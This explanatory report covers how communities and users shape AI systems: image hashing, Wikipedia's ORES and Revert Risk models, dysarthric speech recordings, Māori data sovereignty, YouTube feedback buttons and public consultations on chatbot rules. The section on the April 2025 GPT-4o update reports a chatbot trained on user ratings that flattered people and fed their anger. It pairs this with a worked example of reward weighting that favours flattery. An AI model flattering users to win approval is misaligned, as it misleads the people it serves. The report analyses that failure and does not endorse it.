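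By that month, StopNCII was protecting two million images, 97% more than a year earlier, and had supported over 785,000 cases (UK Safer Internet Centre, *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*, 2025). These figures measure demand for protection, not how many uploads the platforms blocked. Better evidence for the method comes from its use on child sexual abuse images. Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* credits hash matching with the vast majority of the material that companies identify and report to the US clearing house for such cases.

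### The Take It Down Act

Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The law covers AI-generated images of real people, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rules. NCMEC, a US child-protection organisation, runs a separate hashing service, also called Take It Down, for people whose images date from before they turned 18.

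The Act gives victims some power over sites that never joined StopNCII. In November 2025, the UK Safer Internet Centre expected more platforms to need StopNCII's help to comply. The Act applies after a victim finds the image and asks for its removal, while a platform that checks hashes during upload can block the image before anyone sees it. Platforms' duty to find copies covers identical ones, so edited versions can stay online.

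No published figures yet appear to show whether the Act has reduced the spread of these images. The number of removal requests isn't enough to tell, because it could rise if abuse increased or if more victims learned about the law.

The 48-hour deadline could also lead platforms to remove lawful pictures rather than risk a penalty, and someone could exploit this by making a false request. StopNCII has a similar weakness. Nobody looks at the picture when a user creates the hash, so a malicious user could submit the hash of a politician's campaign photograph. The platform's check after a match is therefore important, even though it delays some removals.

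### Recognising a copy and judging a new post

The partner who explained that "go kiss him" was being used as a threat gave Meta a harder problem than a victim who submits a hash. Meta could search for the phrase, but it would find affectionate posts along with the threats, and the people making threats could switch to other words. To detect new threats, a classifier would need examples of threats with different wording and of innocent posts that use the same words. It might also need information about who was speaking and whom they had named.

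Partners mostly use reporting channels to send Meta posts they think it should remove, and have little reason to send harmless posts that look similar. Their complaints about wrongful removals are therefore especially useful for training, because they identify harmless posts that a classifier or reviewer mistook for harmful ones.

Platforms could use matching to handle some abuse that now needs a person's judgement. DRF (2026), a digital rights group, complains that harmful posts about women in public life often receive low priority when they reappear months or years later. A platform could keep hashes of the images it removes and block exact copies without another report, though this wouldn't catch a message that the abuser has rewritten.

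AI-generated images are making detection depend less on matching and more on judgement. A person with an image generator can produce a new fake each time, so a hash of one will not necessarily find the next. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives figures from Report Remove, a British service for under-18s. Analysts confirmed 268 reports involving suspected faked or altered images that met the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, compared with 221 in all of 2025. A classifier could look for images nobody has hashed, but it would make mistakes that a close match to a known picture would avoid.

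Platforms have good reasons to be careful about training on reports. A mistaken label can change decisions about posts that nobody reported, whereas a mistaken hash affects only one picture and its close copies. Reports can also be dishonest. If a classifier learned from the number of complaints, supporters of Myanmar's military could organise to report an activist's posts and train it to remove similar ones. Meta tries to reduce this risk among its partners by checking their backgrounds, requiring independence from government and reviewing new partners after a trial period.

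Examples that a platform chooses internally can also be mislabelled. The Burmese post that Facebook sampled in 2021 criticised the Chinese state, but the reviewer treated it as an attack on Chinese people. Burmese uses the same word for both. In their appeal, the user asked for a review by "someone who understands the Myanmar language." If Facebook had trained its classifier on the reviewer's decision, the classifier could have learned to remove political criticism.

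## Groups that help build or own the training set

The Burmese user who appealed to the Oversight Board wanted a reviewer who understood the language. On Wikipedia, volunteer editors who know their edition's language and rules have labelled examples used to train some of its models. Two other groups have also supplied training data by agreement. People with speech disabilities have recorded themselves for five large technology companies, and a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand has gathered speech to train its own speech recogniser.

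### How editors trained Wikipedia's models

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and most edits go live before anybody checks them. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) puts the total at 290,000 edits a day across all languages. At ten edits a minute, volunteers would need 483 hours of work a day to check them all. If a model picked out the most suspicious tenth, checking only those would take about 48 hours.

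ORES was the service that ran machine-learning models for Wikipedia. It hosted 110 of them in 44 languages, some to detect damaging edits and others to grade articles. Aaron Halfaker led its development at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that owns Wikipedia's servers but leaves most editorial decisions to volunteers.

A volunteer who wanted a model for their language asked the ORES team, which helped define what the model should predict. To train the damage models, editors used a tool called Wiki Labels, where they saw an edit without its author's name and judged whether it was damaging and whether the author had acted in good faith. Volunteers who patrol new edits had explained why they needed both answers. A newcomer who breaks a table while correcting a date needs advice, but someone who types insults into an article may need blocking. The team therefore trained a separate model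 for each question.

The models gave each edit a probability, and the people using them chose how high it had to be before they acted. Halfaker and Geiger's figures for one English model imply that, at a threshold of about 0.3, it would flag about 120 out of 1,000 edits. Of those, 26 would be damaging, and the model would miss another nine damaging edits. Patrollers who check each flagged edit can tolerate 94 false alarms, but a bot that undoes edits automatically would do a lot of harm at that threshold.

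A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia built PatruBOT, which undid any edit that ORES scored above a threshold. The threshold was too low, and confused editors asked the ORES team why ORES rated their work badly. Spanish editors listed the bot's mistakes on a shared page and agreed that it should stop, and a volunteer administrator blocked its account. A bot with a stricter threshold took over in 2018. None of this required retraining the model or getting permission from the Wikimedia Foundation.

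Other complaints did change the models. Italian editors set up a page for reporting false alarms and within hours had sorted them into themes. One theme was the word "ha", which means "has" in Italian but which the model treated as laughter typed by English-speaking vandals. The team took "ha" off the model's list of informal words, left "hahaha" on it, and released a clearly better version.

On Basque Wikipedia, an editor noticed after a year that the article-quality model gave too much weight to category links, which file an article under a subject. The team removed that feature and retrained the model. Its test scores fell slightly, which on its own would have been a reason to reject the change, but editors said the new grades matched their idea of quality better.

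Besides the editors who label the data, the models affect newcomers and people without accounts, whose edits they also score. Soon after ORES launched, the team heard that it was biased against people without accounts. To test this, the team rescored the same edits as if people without accounts had made them all. The type of model then in use flagged nearly every edit as damaging, whereas a newer type could still separate good edits from bad. Hiding names from the labellers had not prevented the problem, because the model received information about the editor separately.

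The Foundation kept control of what ran on its servers. The ORES team, which never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers, had to approve every model. Communities had more control over how they used the scores. Dutch editors at first opposed an article-quality model, partly because they did not want English standards applied to their articles. They agreed to a trial after learning that it would use their own quality scale and that editors could choose whether to see the scores. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Dutch editors refined their shared idea of quality while helping to build the model.

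### What replaced ORES

Wikimedia (2023) announced that it would shut down the ORES servers in early 2024 and move to a new system, Lift Wing. The existing models moved too, but the Foundation stopped developing the damage and good-faith models. It recommended a replacement called Revert Risk, including in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop*, a page on its public task tracker. Revert Risk predicts whether other editors will revert (undo) an edit. It learns from the record of past reverts, so nobody has to label anything.

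The Foundation had strong reasons. On a Wikimedia mailing list, Chris (2023), from the machine-learning team, wrote that years of work had produced editor-labelled models for only about 33 of 330 wikis, and that the other communities got no benefit from them. Luca Toscano, an engineer on the same team, added that most of the models relied on data from years earlier and that nobody had ever retrained them. A small team could update a few shared models much more easily than several hundred separate ones.

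Halfaker, who had left the Foundation by then, objected in the same discussion that editors revert each other for many reasons besides damage, and that a model that predicts reverts no longer separates vandalism from honest mistakes. Halfaker also asked whether the Foundation had discussed the change with editors. Toscano replied that people who had switched were very happy, and that the team had received almost no requests about the older models in nearly two years.

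Many wikis that never had a damage model now have Revert Risk. The Foundation chose a single threshold, the same for every wiki, for the filter that patrollers use to find suspicious edits. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters* (2023), separate thresholds were technically possible but could have been hard to maintain.

Communities have more say over Automoderator, a newer tool that uses Revert Risk to undo edits automatically. Each wiki can switch it on or off and set its threshold. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Enable AutoModerator on tr.wiki* contains Turkish Wikipedia's checklist, which starts with getting editors' agreement and includes a page for reporting errors. Ukrainian Wikipedia turned Automoderator off after reviewing how often it reverted good edits.

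But no regular process yet feeds those error reports into training. In June 2023, Foundation staff proposed using them to retrain the model, perhaps every week, and a researcher was confident this would improve it substantially. The proposal, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Retrain revert risk models on a regular basis* (2023), was still open in March 2026. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide a recommendation on the optimal retraining frequency for ML models* (2025), the Foundation's researchers separately recommended retraining at least once a year, because the model's precision (the share of flagged edits that are actually reverted) falls by about 1% a year. Retraining on newer reverts would keep the model current but would not teach it why editors made them.

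### Twelve editors test the models

Wiki Labels gave each edit to one editor working alone, so a label might reflect that person's opinion more than the community's. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lets editors label edits together. Each editor records a personal label and their confidence in it. The group also keeps a shared label, which starts as the first person's choice and which anyone can change. Editors settle disagreements by discussion, as is Wikipedia's custom, rather than by counting votes.

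Twelve editors of English Wikipedia used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. The researchers asked each of them for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days. Everyone exceeded the minimum of 50 labels, and half contributed more than 150. The researchers offered each editor $150, but some declined it because they saw the work as part of volunteering.

To check the labels, the researchers had the group relabel 90 edits that already had labels from Wiki Labels. The two sets of labels differed on 33 edits. Five other editors then judged those 33 through ordinary Wikipedia discussion, without seeing the earlier answers, and agreed with Wikibench more often than with Wiki Labels. The check was small, but it suggests that discussion produced labels closer to what other editors would accept.

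Just over half of the 757 edits received labels from at least two people, and editors agreed confidently about most of those. When editors disagreed and were unsure, the edit was probably ambiguous, but confident editors who disagreed were more likely to hold different views about what Wikipedia should be. In one such case, an edit split a link. Some editors called this damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others said it made the text easier to read. A model trained on a single editor's yes-or-no label would have learned that editor's view as the correct answer.

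The researchers then used the shared labels to compare the old ORES damage model with Revert Risk. They calculated each model's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen damaging edit higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. ORES got 0.84 and Revert Risk got 0.79. The Foundation's own tests had favoured Revert Risk, but those tests measured how well each model predicted reverts.

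One edit shows why the two tests can disagree. An editor was repairing vandalism, and the vandal kept undoing the repairs. Revert Risk correctly predicted that somebody would revert the repair, but the score would have led a patroller looking for vandals to the editor making the repairs.

I would not read too much into a gap of 0.05 on 757 edits from one wiki, particularly because Halfaker led the development of ORES and helped write the Wikibench paper. For most wikis, the choice was also between Revert Risk and no model. But Wikibench gives editors a way to challenge the Foundation's choice of model with evidence, which neither Meta's partners nor Austin's school district has. Wikibench produces test data, so the Foundation would still have to decide whether to act on the results.

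### Recordings from people with speech disabilities

Many people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy or ALS (a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles) have dysarthria, which makes speech slurred, quiet or slow. In 2023 the best speech recognisers got as little as 1.4% of words wrong in typical speech but around 18% in dysarthric speech, according to IPM Newsroom's *U of I project aims to make voice technology more accessible*.

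One cause was a shortage of recordings. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that until 2023 the largest suitable public collection in English had 22 hours of speech from 16 people.

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign set up the Speech Accessibility Project to record many more. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund it. The university collects the recordings, protects participants' privacy and manages researchers' access, according to the project's *Frequently asked questions*. By the end of June 2024, it had shared 235,000 speech samples with the five companies. The first phase covered Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and the effects of stroke.

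Participants record themselves at home. Lingraphica's *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, a recruitment page for people who have had a stroke, asks for 600 samples, which take about seven hours to record. Participants have up to three months to finish and can earn up to $180, and a helper can earn up to $90.

Nearly 15 partner organisations put the university in touch with possible participants. They also helped design the recording process, and the university adapted the prompts and software to different conditions. Partner staff often mentored participants, helping those who got stuck and reminding people to continue if they were able. The project's leader, Mark Hasegawa-Johnson, said the partners gave it credibility (Speech Accessibility Project (2025)). Someone with ALS might reasonably hesitate to send Amazon hours of voice recordings, but agree when a patient group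 they know explains who will hold them.

### Word error rates before and after training

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is its word error rate (WER). A person first writes down what the speaker said. Software then compares this with the recogniser's transcript and counts the words it substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). It divides the total by the number of words the speaker said (N):

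WER = (S + D + I) / N

Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the speaker says "how do you spell exercise". One recogniser's only mistake was writing "feel" instead of "spell", which is one error in five words, or 20%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which has one substitution and one deletion, or 40%. Most readers would prefer the second transcript. The researchers therefore also scored how well each transcript kept the speaker's meaning. The second got 90% and the first 42%.

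In 2025 the project ran a public competition to see how much its recordings could help. The data consisted of about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people, and teams trained their systems on the recordings from 369 of them. The organisers kept the final test recordings on a private server, and none of the speakers or sentences in them appeared in the training data. A low error rate therefore meant that a system could recognise unfamiliar sentences from speakers it had not been trained on.

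| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Whisper-large-v2, without fine-tuning | 17.82% |
| Whisper-large-v2, fine-tuned on the project's recordings | 10.51% |
| Nvidia's Parakeet, fine-tuned on the project's recordings (winner) | 8.11% |

The winner made less than half as many errors as the unmodified Whisper, but it started from a different model. The two Whisper results are a fairer guide to the value of the recordings. Errors fell by about 41% between them, although some of that gain probably came from the team's processing of the audio beforehand and cleanup of the transcripts afterwards. Ten of the 22 teams failed to beat the unmodified Whisper on word error rate, so good recordings did not guarantee a better recogniser.

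Parkinson's patients supplied 73% of the training audio, because the project had recruited only them for most of 2023. Yet the top five systems improved more for people with ALS (from 16.88% to an average of 7.36%) than for people with Parkinson's (from 17.09% to 10.06%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in the test may have differed less from one another.

The winning system's error rates also varied widely among speakers with Parkinson's. The average per speaker was 9.6%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so the system must still have served some of them very badly. The test included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke to give separate results for them.

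None of this shows whether Siri, Alexa or any other released product improved. The teams fine-tuned publicly available models, and the recordings were made for the project rather than during everyday use, such as speaking to a device across a noisy kitchen. To show that the recordings improved a product, a company would need to train one version with them and one without, then test both on people whose voices were in neither version's training data. The five companies are well placed to run this test because they have the recordings and their employees helped write the competition paper.

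The project has a second competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and in May 2026 it began recruiting people who stutter and people who are deaf or hard of hearing (Speech Accessibility Project (2026)). Adults in Texas, Washington and Illinois, where the university is based, can't take part because of state privacy laws.

### Te Hiku Media keeps its recordings

*The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) describes Te Hiku Media as a charitable media organisation that belongs to and serves Māori. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers working with its language project recorded and annotated 300 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language. *Power to the People* (2022) describes this as enough to build speech recognition, spell-checkers and grammar tools. It is nearly three quarters as much speech as the Illinois competition used, and was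 collected in a small fraction of the time, though most of Te Hiku's speakers presumably needed less help with recording.

Te Hiku then trained its own speech recogniser on the community's data, according to *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (2025). Māori speakers annotated the recordings. Many people switch between Māori and English as they talk, and a recogniser can learn to handle both only after someone who knows Māori has marked which words belong to which language.

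The community refused to release the recordings, although companies could have used them too and open-data norms would have encouraged Te Hiku to share them. *Power to the People* gives the reasons as autonomy and the right to self-determination. Māori must carry out any project that uses their data, and the project must directly benefit them. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) places this position in a wider dispute over companies that use communities' data without consent. It explains that Māori data sovereignty means holding anyone who uses the data to Māori laws and standards. By contrast, an ordinary open licence would let a company build a product from the recordings and sell it back to the people who made them.

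Because of the refusal, a Māori speaker whose phone misunderstands them gets no help from Te Hiku's recordings unless Te Hiku and the phone's maker agree on terms. The refusal also can't stop a company from training on Māori speech it finds elsewhere. Te Hiku has built an alternative to the companies' products rather than correcting them.

*Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Speakers translate sentences and record speech, and elders review the results. The community governs both the platform and the data. It does not yet have a speech recogniser, but the collection is meant to be the foundation for one.

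### Why these groups got further

All three groups worked on questions that a contributor could answer about a single example, such as whether an edit was damaging or which words someone had said. Contributors could still disagree, as with the divided link, but a developer could use their answers directly as labels. Austin's firefighters want a car to behave sensibly around hoses, crowds and hand signals, and they would first have to break that goal into many smaller questions.

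It also helped that someone could run the system and measure its errors. Wikipedia's scores are public, and the speech teams started with models that anyone can download. Austin's school district can count the violations its cameras record, but it can't run Waymo's software on the recorded scenes.

Money mattered, though perhaps less than the companies' willingness to use the recordings. At the highest advertised rates, paying 524 speakers would cost about $94,000, and paying a helper for each would add $47,000. Staff, transcription and software would add further costs. Many patient groups couldn't afford the total, but it would be trivial for Amazon or Apple, which could win customers with a better recogniser. The recordings also posed little risk to the companies, whereas evidence that a robotaxi endangers children can lead to a recall.

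The groups dealt with the imbalance of power in different ways. A university acted as an intermediary between the speakers and the companies. Wikipedia's editors worked with a non-profit that shared many of their values, and they could block a bot themselves. Te Hiku avoided the problem by owning both the recordings and the speech recogniser.

Contributing was still a considerable burden. One English damage model used 19,445 labelled edits. If each took 30 seconds, volunteers spent about 160 hours on it, and some models needed more. Speakers in the Illinois competition each supplied about 48 minutes of audio on average. If they all needed the seven hours that Lingraphica estimates for people who have had a stroke, the project received about seven minutes of speech and paid about $26 for each hour of their effort. They also gave up some privacy, because a voice can identify a person and these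 recordings come with a diagnosis.

Because Te Hiku owns the data, it also has to store the recordings, decide who may use them and pay to keep its speech recogniser current. But it can decide when to retrain, whereas Wikipedia's editors spent years labelling edits for models that the Wikimedia Foundation mostly never retrained and then stopped developing.

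## User ratings and public consultations for recommenders and chatbots

Wikipedia's editors had to learn a labelling tool before they could help train a model, whereas YouTube viewers and ChatGPT users can give a rating by pressing a button. Anthropic and OpenAI have also consulted about a thousand people at a time on how a chatbot should behave, which is slower. Ratings have clearly helped make at least one released chatbot worse. The consultations have changed some of the companies' written rules, but their effect on released models is much harder to see.

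### YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube's recommender picks the videos that each viewer sees on the site's homepage and beside other videos. A viewer who dislikes its choices can press "Dislike", "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or remove a video from their watch history. In 2022 the non-profit behind the Firefox browser tested all four controls, and it published the results in Mozilla's *Does this button work?*

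The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser tool that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups. The button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback in each group, except in a comparison group, where it sent none. Research assistants and a machine-learning model then judged whether later recommendations resembled a video the volunteer had rejected. Mozilla counted those as bad recommendations and calculated how many each kind of feedback had prevented.

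| Control | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

A viewer who would otherwise have seen 100 unwanted videos would still see 88 of them after pressing "Dislike". One volunteer rejected a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" in December 2021. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended it again, along with dozens of videos about people who had swallowed glowsticks, lava lamps and similar objects. According to Engadget, some volunteers also tried to avoid unwanted videos by watching while logged out or through a VPN, which hides a user's location.

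"Don't recommend channel" probably did best because it is the clearest instruction. It works much like a fixed rule against one source, though similar videos from other channels can still appear. A dislike is harder to interpret because the viewer may want fewer videos on the subject, or may love the subject but think this video was badly made.

YouTube told The Verge that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a fair reason not to treat one click as a ban on a subject, but a weak defence of a "Not interested" button that has almost no effect.

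Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick later got a much better result for the "Not interested" button. They ran automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. The button removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the accounts' homepages on average, although none of the methods they tried had much effect on the recommendations beside a video. The accounts clicked more persistently than most people would, which may explain part of the gap between 88% and Mozilla's 11%. YouTube may also have improved the button between the two studies.

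Both audits measured whether clicking a button improved the recommendations of the person who clicked, but not whether it changed what anyone else saw. If a video falsely accuses a shopkeeper of fraud, a viewer can try to keep it off their own homepage. The shopkeeper needs it kept off potential customers' homepages, and none of the four buttons offers that.

### From a thumbs-up to a reward

A rating of a chatbot's answer can affect everyone who uses the chatbot, because the developer may use the rating to train the model. But a thumbs-up applies to only one answer, and training needs scores for new answers. Developers commonly solve this by training a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. They can then use its predictions to score as many new answers as they like.

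OpenAI combines several such scores. They include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Each score's weight affects what the chatbot learns. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used in April 2025, but an example with hypothetical weights shows how a useful signal can do damage.

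Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to quit his job and spend his savings on opening a cheese shop. A candid answer asks about the rent and the number of likely customers, and a flattering one calls the plan inspired. The company's main measure gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The reward model predicts that users would approve of the candid answer half the time (0.5) and the flattering one nine times in ten (0.9). If w is the weight on user approval, an answer's total score is:

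(1 − w) × main measure + w × predicted approval

Raising w from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the candid answer's score from 0.74 to 0.68 and raises the flattering answer's from 0.66 to 0.72. The flattering answer scores higher once w passes one third, even though the candid answer still does better on the main measure. Training would then push the model towards flattery in every conversation like this one.

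### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI believes something like this happened when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For the next one, it added users' ratings to the training, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

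The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests. The company then gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The new model's users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery, and the company had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts against its users' approval and released the model.

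The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people and fuelling their anger. The company edited the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If training had taught the model to win approval, a test that measured approval would make it look better. The expert testers were useful because they judged something other than approval.

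The ratings were probably one of several causes, because the update contained other changes. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of past conversations also made the flattery worse. The company has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add tests for flattery, and block a release over bad behaviour even when metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. These changes are sensible, and most make OpenAI less dependent on ratings.

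### What a click leaves out

A woman who is furious with her sister might ask ChatGPT to help write a message cutting off contact. If the chatbot tells her she is right and writes the message, she may give it a thumbs-up within a minute. A month later, she may regret sending it, but she is unlikely to go back and change her rating, and her sister cannot rate the response.

Collecting more ratings does not solve either problem. If 90 of 100 people approve of an answer, the true approval rate among people who click is uncertain by about six percentage points in either direction. With a million ratings, the uncertainty shrinks to about 0.06 points. The company then knows almost exactly what share of them liked the answer when they read it, but not what share were glad of it later. The people who click may also differ from those who don't, and some may rate dishonestly.

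A company could ask users again after a month, which would reveal some regrets, but fewer people would answer, and all of them would still be users. OpenAI's promised shift to long-term satisfaction might help the woman who sent the message, but it would help her sister only if the sisters' interests coincided.

Ratings are also limited by the answers people are given to rate. Suppose a chatbot writes four replies to a man whose brother wants to borrow money, and all four advise him to set firm boundaries. If refusing family is unthinkable to him, he can only choose the politest of the four, and the developer doesn't learn what advice he wanted.

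*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proposes fixing this by deliberately making the candidate answers differ. Its researchers found that simple changes to the prompts could do this, and that training methods then became much better at learning preferences that vary between people. They used the approach to collect and publicly release 233,319 comparisons in several languages from people in five countries. A developer could learn from such data that people disagree about lending to a brother, where ordinary ratings might have suggested a consensus. The developer would still need to decide what the chatbot should tell each of them.

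### Rules from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic tried asking people for general rules. It trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles, or constitution. A model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and those choices become training signal. Anyone who can change the list can therefore influence the training without labelling answers.

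In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited members of the American public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match the sample by race, and they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

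The participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

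Polis divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chances that a member of each group would agree with it:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. The method favours statements that both groups accept over those that one large group strongly supports. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other would score 0.765 and be included. One with 98% and 60% would score 0.588 and be excluded, although 79% of all participants would support it if the groups were equal in size.

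The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities.

### Testing the public's model

Huang and colleagues then trained two models, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the other training data, the number of training steps and the random starting values, so any consistent difference between the models could be attributed to the constitutions. Neither Austin's school district nor the people who recorded their speech for Amazon and Apple have had a test as well controlled as this of what their data did.

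The two models were almost equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the other. They differed more clearly on a test of social bias, whose questions leave out the information needed to answer them. One might describe an old man and a young man booking a taxi by phone and ask which of them struggled. A model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

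The constitutions also seem to have affected how the models handled controversy. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, however, the public's model refused more often, which is consistent with people's request for an impartial chatbot. As a result, its answers matched those of Americans slightly less well, by two to three percentage points, across the political spectrum.

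Human raters found the models about equally helpful. The models' harm scores differed by 22 Elo points, a small gap that means raters would favour one model over the other about 53% of the time. It is unclear which model did better, because the paper labels the measure "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text.

The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. The bias results fit the public's emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, but the study does not show which principles produced them. The study also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, so participants never decided what the model should do, for example, when an honest answer would be unkind.

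### OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec

OpenAI asked about specific answers instead. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes recruiting about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices.

OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with it about 80% of the time. That suggests broad support for the Spec, but OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data. Some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

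The company used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and checked whether that wording brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading every response by hand would become impractical with many more participants.

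OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, reproduces one of the adopted changes. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. For example, a chatbot could write a speech for any candidate to give to the whole electorate. OpenAI treated the new wording as clarifying what it already meant.

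OpenAI did not adopt two more ambitious requests. Many participants wanted the chatbot to tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI feared that campaigns would use this to target individuals on a huge scale. A large share also wanted the chatbot to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it agreed in principle but needed more research and better safeguards first.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not adopting some changes. Participants had judged one answer at a time, and a person who sees a single letter to young nurses about a hospital levy has no reason to think about ten million of them. But OpenAI never showed participants its final proposals, so it can't be sure that the changes it adopted were the ones they wanted.

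### Recording people's reasons

The same exercise produced data on why people preferred one answer to another. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. After cleaning the data, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn him of the legal risks, and some also wanted it to avoid scolding him. OpenAI could not have learned both preferences from a thumbs-down on a preachy answer.

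The researchers released two versions of the data, and the full version keeps criteria that conflict. To score an answer, they take each criterion it meets, multiply that criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and add up the results. Because the fourth root of 16 is two, a criterion that 16 people rated counts only twice as much as one that a single person wrote and rated equally highly.

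The shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. It is easier to use, but the researchers warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. A developer that trained on this version would lose many of the disagreements that made the data valuable.

To check the scores, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the scores are a poor guide to what any particular person wants. They predicted the group's combined ranking fairly well, getting about three quarters of the comparisons right.

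### From written rules to released models

At least one idea from the American consultation reached a released product. Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3 reports that the company added one principle from Collective Constitutional AI, encouraging respect for disability rights, to Claude's existing constitution. Anthropic does not appear to have tested Claude 3 with and without the principle, so its effect on the model's answers is unknown.

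The disability principle can't have survived in its original form, because in January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document explaining how it wants Claude to think and why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says this document emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's relies more on rules. A general commitment to treating people fairly could cover much of what the disability principle required, but it is unclear whether the public's contribution influenced the new text.

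Public input has influenced OpenAI's Model Spec more than once. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of that February's changes. A clarification on political content was due in the first release after August 2025. OpenAI scores answers partly on whether they follow the Spec, so changing its wording can change how models are trained.

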